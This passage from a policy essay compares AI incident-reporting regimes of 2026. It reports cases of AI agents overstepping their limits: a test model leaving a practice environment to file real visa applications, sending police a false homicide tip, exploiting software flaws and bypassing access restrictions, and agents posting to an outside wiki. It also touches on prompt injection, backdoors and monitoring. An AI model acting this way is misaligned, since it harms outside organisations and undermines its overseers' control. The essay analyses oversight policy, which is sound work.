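OpenAI said it had treated the 18,000 unwanted posts on the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The Next Web reports that OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident. A security team has an established procedure for containing an incident and telling the victim, while a research team that notices odd behaviour may keep it for a later paper. The wiki's owner had reason to want a message in either case, because the posts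 were a nuisance even without a break-in.

OpenAI conceded that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, and promised a framework within weeks. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared as promised on 16 September 2026, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The framework covers which examples of misalignment OpenAI will report, how the disclosure process works and what each report will include. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

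The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can change it at any time. OpenAI also decides what is serious enough to disclose, as it did with its agents' activity at Australia's health statistics institute. Australians learned of the Medicare intrusion from their prime minister, a week after OpenAI published the framework.

### Anthropic's visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

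In another case, a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic published an account of these and other incidents on 9 October. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the models had also exploited basic software flaws to run commands and bypassed restrictions on access to some public data. Anthropic said it had notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the agencies because some affected parties had asked it not to.

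Anthropic restricted some of its models' internet access during testing and has since revised its evaluation process, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). It found the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, at least eight days later. In July, it had taken three days to give notice.

It probably had no legal duty to report the visa forms, because nobody's data leaked and the applications seem to have caused none of the harms listed in the American state laws or the EU's Code of Practice.

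### The White House demand for immediate disclosure

On the day Anthropic published its account, the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It called this "not optional" in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

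The legal basis is weak. The task force cited no statute, relying on national security and a memorandum of understanding with the leading American developers. The memorandum may be the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Fischer and Presta describe as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed the accord. Such a memorandum normally depends on cooperation and cannot bind a company that has not signed it. The statement also left enforcement and penalties unclear.

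Developers may comply anyway, because the government can put pressure on those that refuse. For example, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission co-chairs the task force. The commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a developer that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one.

Even a willing company would find the demand hard to follow. The task force did not define an incident or specify how many hours "immediately" means. In mid-October it put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. As of early December, no finished process appears to be public. Until there is one, each developer has to decide which mistakes count and whom in the government to call.

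### The federal definition of a control incident

The next day, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published more detailed advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices, the last three of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

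The agencies' main contribution is to define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator has imposed. The operator's rules can be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the company. It need not involve hacking either, since the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders.

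Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, which seems right. The model was supposed to stay in a practice environment but ended up in a live government process. The wiki posts would probably qualify too, unless OpenAI had allowed its agents to write on outside websites.

The definition excludes actions that result from prompt injection or from a backdoor deliberately built into a model. The agencies treat such actions as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. This distinction is useful for researchers who want to know what models do unprompted, but less useful for deciding what to report, since an operator often cannot tell on the first day whether its agent made a mistake or followed hidden text. Data breach notices avoid this problem because the duty to send one does not depend on the cause.

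It is also unclear which actions are "significant". The agencies leave work on incident severity scores for later and advise companies to set their own severity criteria. Until that work is done, two developers could score the same event differently and reach opposite conclusions about whether to report it.

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Developers are supposed to coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so victims can't enforce them. If a developer says nothing, the organisation its agent entered is no better off than it would be without the practices.

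### Australian and British plans

Australia is closer to a binding rule but does not have one yet. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident. The third, as published by PM&C, is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and agentic cyber incidents.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that Australia will require AI companies to report hacks, and the headline of CNA's *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) uses the word "mandatory". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. These accounts can all be right because the government announced plans that go beyond the recommendations. Bot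 Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says the government plans to create a regulator that can enforce significant penalties and to introduce an AI bill in 2027. The government is considering six obligations for AI companies, including one to notify it rapidly of incidents.

When a reporter asked Prime Minister Albanese whether the Medicare intrusion would have broken the proposed rules, he did not answer directly. The answer may depend on how the bill defines "misaligned behaviour", a term that could cover anything from hacking a government portal to giving a user bad advice.

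In a letter of 12 October, Australia's parliamentary inquiry instead recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) also reports that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting in Australia. An independent expert could report an incident that the company would prefer to treat as a research finding, as OpenAI did with the wiki. But the expert would still depend on the company for access to its logs, and the arrangement would work only for a few large developers.

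The British plan is at an earlier stage. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The proposed subjects include disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight and independent checks. Britain has not yet settled who would report, to whom or by when, and even an agreed compact would probably need national laws to bind companies.

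### Would any of these rules cover the retailer's leak?

The table compares the proposals and applies each one to the Irish retailer's leak as if the retailer operated in the country concerned.

| Instrument | Legal force | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | The retailer's leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's framework, 16 September 2026 | Voluntary | Misalignment that OpenAI chooses to report | None that others can enforce | The public | No |
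| White House task force's demand, 9 October | Political demand with no statute cited | "Incidents" involving a developer's models; no definition | "Immediately"; no number of hours | Affected organisations and the public; federal process unfinished | Not the retailer; read literally, perhaps the model's developer |
| Australian inquiry's letter, 12 October | Advice to the government | Safety findings and incidents at leading AI companies | Not set | Not set | No |
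| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October | Voluntary | Control incidents and near misses | None that is binding | Affected parties, the three agencies and the public | Possibly |
| Australian review's third recommendation, accepted 10 November | Commitment to consider a duty | Misaligned behaviour, agentic cyber incidents and possibly others | "Time-bound"; no period set | Not set, but probably the government | Unlikely, because the planned duties are for AI companies |
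| UK's proposed compact, 30 November | Proposal for an international agreement | "Risks and incidents"; no definition | Not set | Not set | Unknown |

The federal practices come closest to covering this leak. The retailer had told its agent to attach supporting records where useful, but nobody told it to send a contractor the details of 3,000 customers. A retailer surely has at least an implicit policy against that. On this reading, the leak was a control incident unless hidden instructions caused it.

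One good objection is that the permission check allowed the post and required no human approval, so the agent arguably did not compromise any control the retailer imposed. Another is that the practices are meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They "may also apply to deployers" of such agents, but the agencies were probably not thinking of a support agent that answers tickets.

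The retailer would get more from the practices on prevention, which include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires.

### Harm or near miss

A rule triggered by harm is easier to apply because a company can count injuries or stolen records, but the authorities learn of an incident only after it has caused harm. The federal practices therefore include near misses, which they define as events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident without becoming one.

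Suppose a developer's test agent finds a working password for a hospital's computers, and a network filter blocks the login. Nobody has been harmed and no data have leaked, so a harm-based law would not require a report. But if five developers reported the same thing, investigators might discover that a popular testing tool stores real passwords where agents can find them. Hoefer similarly argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, and adds that the think tank GovAI has recommended extending reporting to them.

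Reporting every near miss separately could produce a large volume of reports that would tell a regulator little. Anthropic's July review found only six test runs that had reached real organisations, but controls may have blocked attempts in many more. It would make more sense to require a prompt report when an agent gets past a control and reaches an outside system, and a periodic summary of near misses. The summary could give the number of blocked attempts, the types of control involved and any pattern the developer has noticed.

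### Speed or completeness

A short reporting deadline can achieve little by itself when an incident is detected late, as the false police tip shows. A model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened that delay by only a week or so. Similarly, the first visa application had been in the State Department's system for about four months before Anthropic found it.

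Developers should therefore also be required to look for incidents. The federal practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity and testing whether the monitors work. A binding version could require developers to review the logs of any test with internet access within a few days. It could also adopt HIPAA's reasonable diligence standard.

Demands for complete reports, however, can encourage developers to delay reporting. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office, but according to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Another developer might think it safer to wait until it has a full account, which is the mistake OpenAI made in Australia.

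The GDPR's phased notices are a reasonable solution, as long as the authority judges the first notice by what the developer knew at the time. If the authority treats every gap in that notice as a violation, developers will wait longer to report.

### Confidential or public reports

A candid report might state that an engineer noticed the agent behaving strangely on Monday and nobody stopped it until Thursday. Other developers could learn from that, but Hoefer points out that the report would be just as valuable to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew and when. A company that expects this will let its lawyers write the report, and they may leave out the most useful parts.

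The Australian review's fourth recommendation is that the government explore ways to support timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting developers' disclosures. The model for this protection is Australia's existing "Limited Use" protection, which restricts what agencies may do with information that companies give them about cyberattacks.

Such protection should cover the report but not the facts behind it. If a developer's agent stole a company's files, the company should still be able to obtain the logs in court, even if it cannot use the developer's analysis of its own failings. Otherwise a developer could shield itself from a lawsuit by filing a report first.

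Complete confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether companies are reporting what they should. California's reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and reports under the EU's Code of Practice are not made public either. In the wiki case, outsiders revealed the incident.

Anthropic's October report is a workable compromise. It described what the models had done without naming every agency, and the agencies knew they were involved. A law could similarly require a detailed confidential report, direct notice to the affected organisation and a short public summary.

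### Developers only or all operators

Most of the proposals would require developers to report incidents, with good reason. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and the best-known intrusions of 2026 happened during those companies' own training and tests. A duty on all operators would cover every shop that uses an AI support agent, and most of them would have little to add to the breach notice they must already send.

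A developer may never find out what its model does at a customer's company, because some providers store no inputs or outputs for approved customers. If agents at 20 shops all posted files containing database keys, each shop would see one mistake and the developer might see none of them.

The federal agencies have not settled how to divide the work. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists future work that includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, and sharing incident information.

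A light duty on operators might be enough. An operator would tell its model provider when an agent causes a serious failure, and the provider would report to the authorities if it saw a pattern. The EU AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to do something similar. The operator would need to send only the model version, the tools involved and a description of the error, without any customer data.

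### The case against a separate regime

Many objections to a separate regime are familiar from cybersecurity. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* notes that a single incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The government is trying to reduce this overlap. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the pending federal cyber rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). An AI report would add another form for staff to complete in the same few days when they are trying to stop the agent and find out what it did.

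More reports do not always provide more useful information. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, told a hearing that CISA was "deluged with information that's not helpful to them", according to GovCIO's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*. Banks have an interest in reporting less, but the concern is reasonable, because a loose definition of misaligned behaviour could produce thousands of reports about agents that misread an instruction.

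The best objection to a special rule for agents is that technology-neutral law already works. It does for the retailer, because the GDPR applies to its leak whether or not an agent was involved. A special rule would also give companies a reason to argue about whether their software was an agent.

That objection is much weaker when an agent enters someone else's system, because breach law does not require the operator to disclose it. Breach law also does not cover the visa forms or the wiki, so harmonising existing reporting forms would not have produced a report about either.

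Whether two reports are duplicates also depends on their purposes. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to public policy purposes. A breach notice helps people protect themselves and lets the regulator check that they can. A report on a control incident would help developers and regulators learn how models get past their limits. The Hugging Face intrusion was relevant to both purposes, so two authorities had good reason to want different facts about it. The retailer's leak is relevant mostly to the purpose of a breach notice.

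Where the facts overlap, an authority can add questions to an existing form. Mascellino reports that CISA recently did this for cyberattacks by adding detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Data protection authorities could ask whether an AI agent made the disclosure, and which model and tools it was using.

This would take the retailer a minute or two, and the Data Protection Commission could then see whether other shops had reported the same export tool. The benefit would shrink if the EU raised its threshold so that only high-risk breaches had to be reported.
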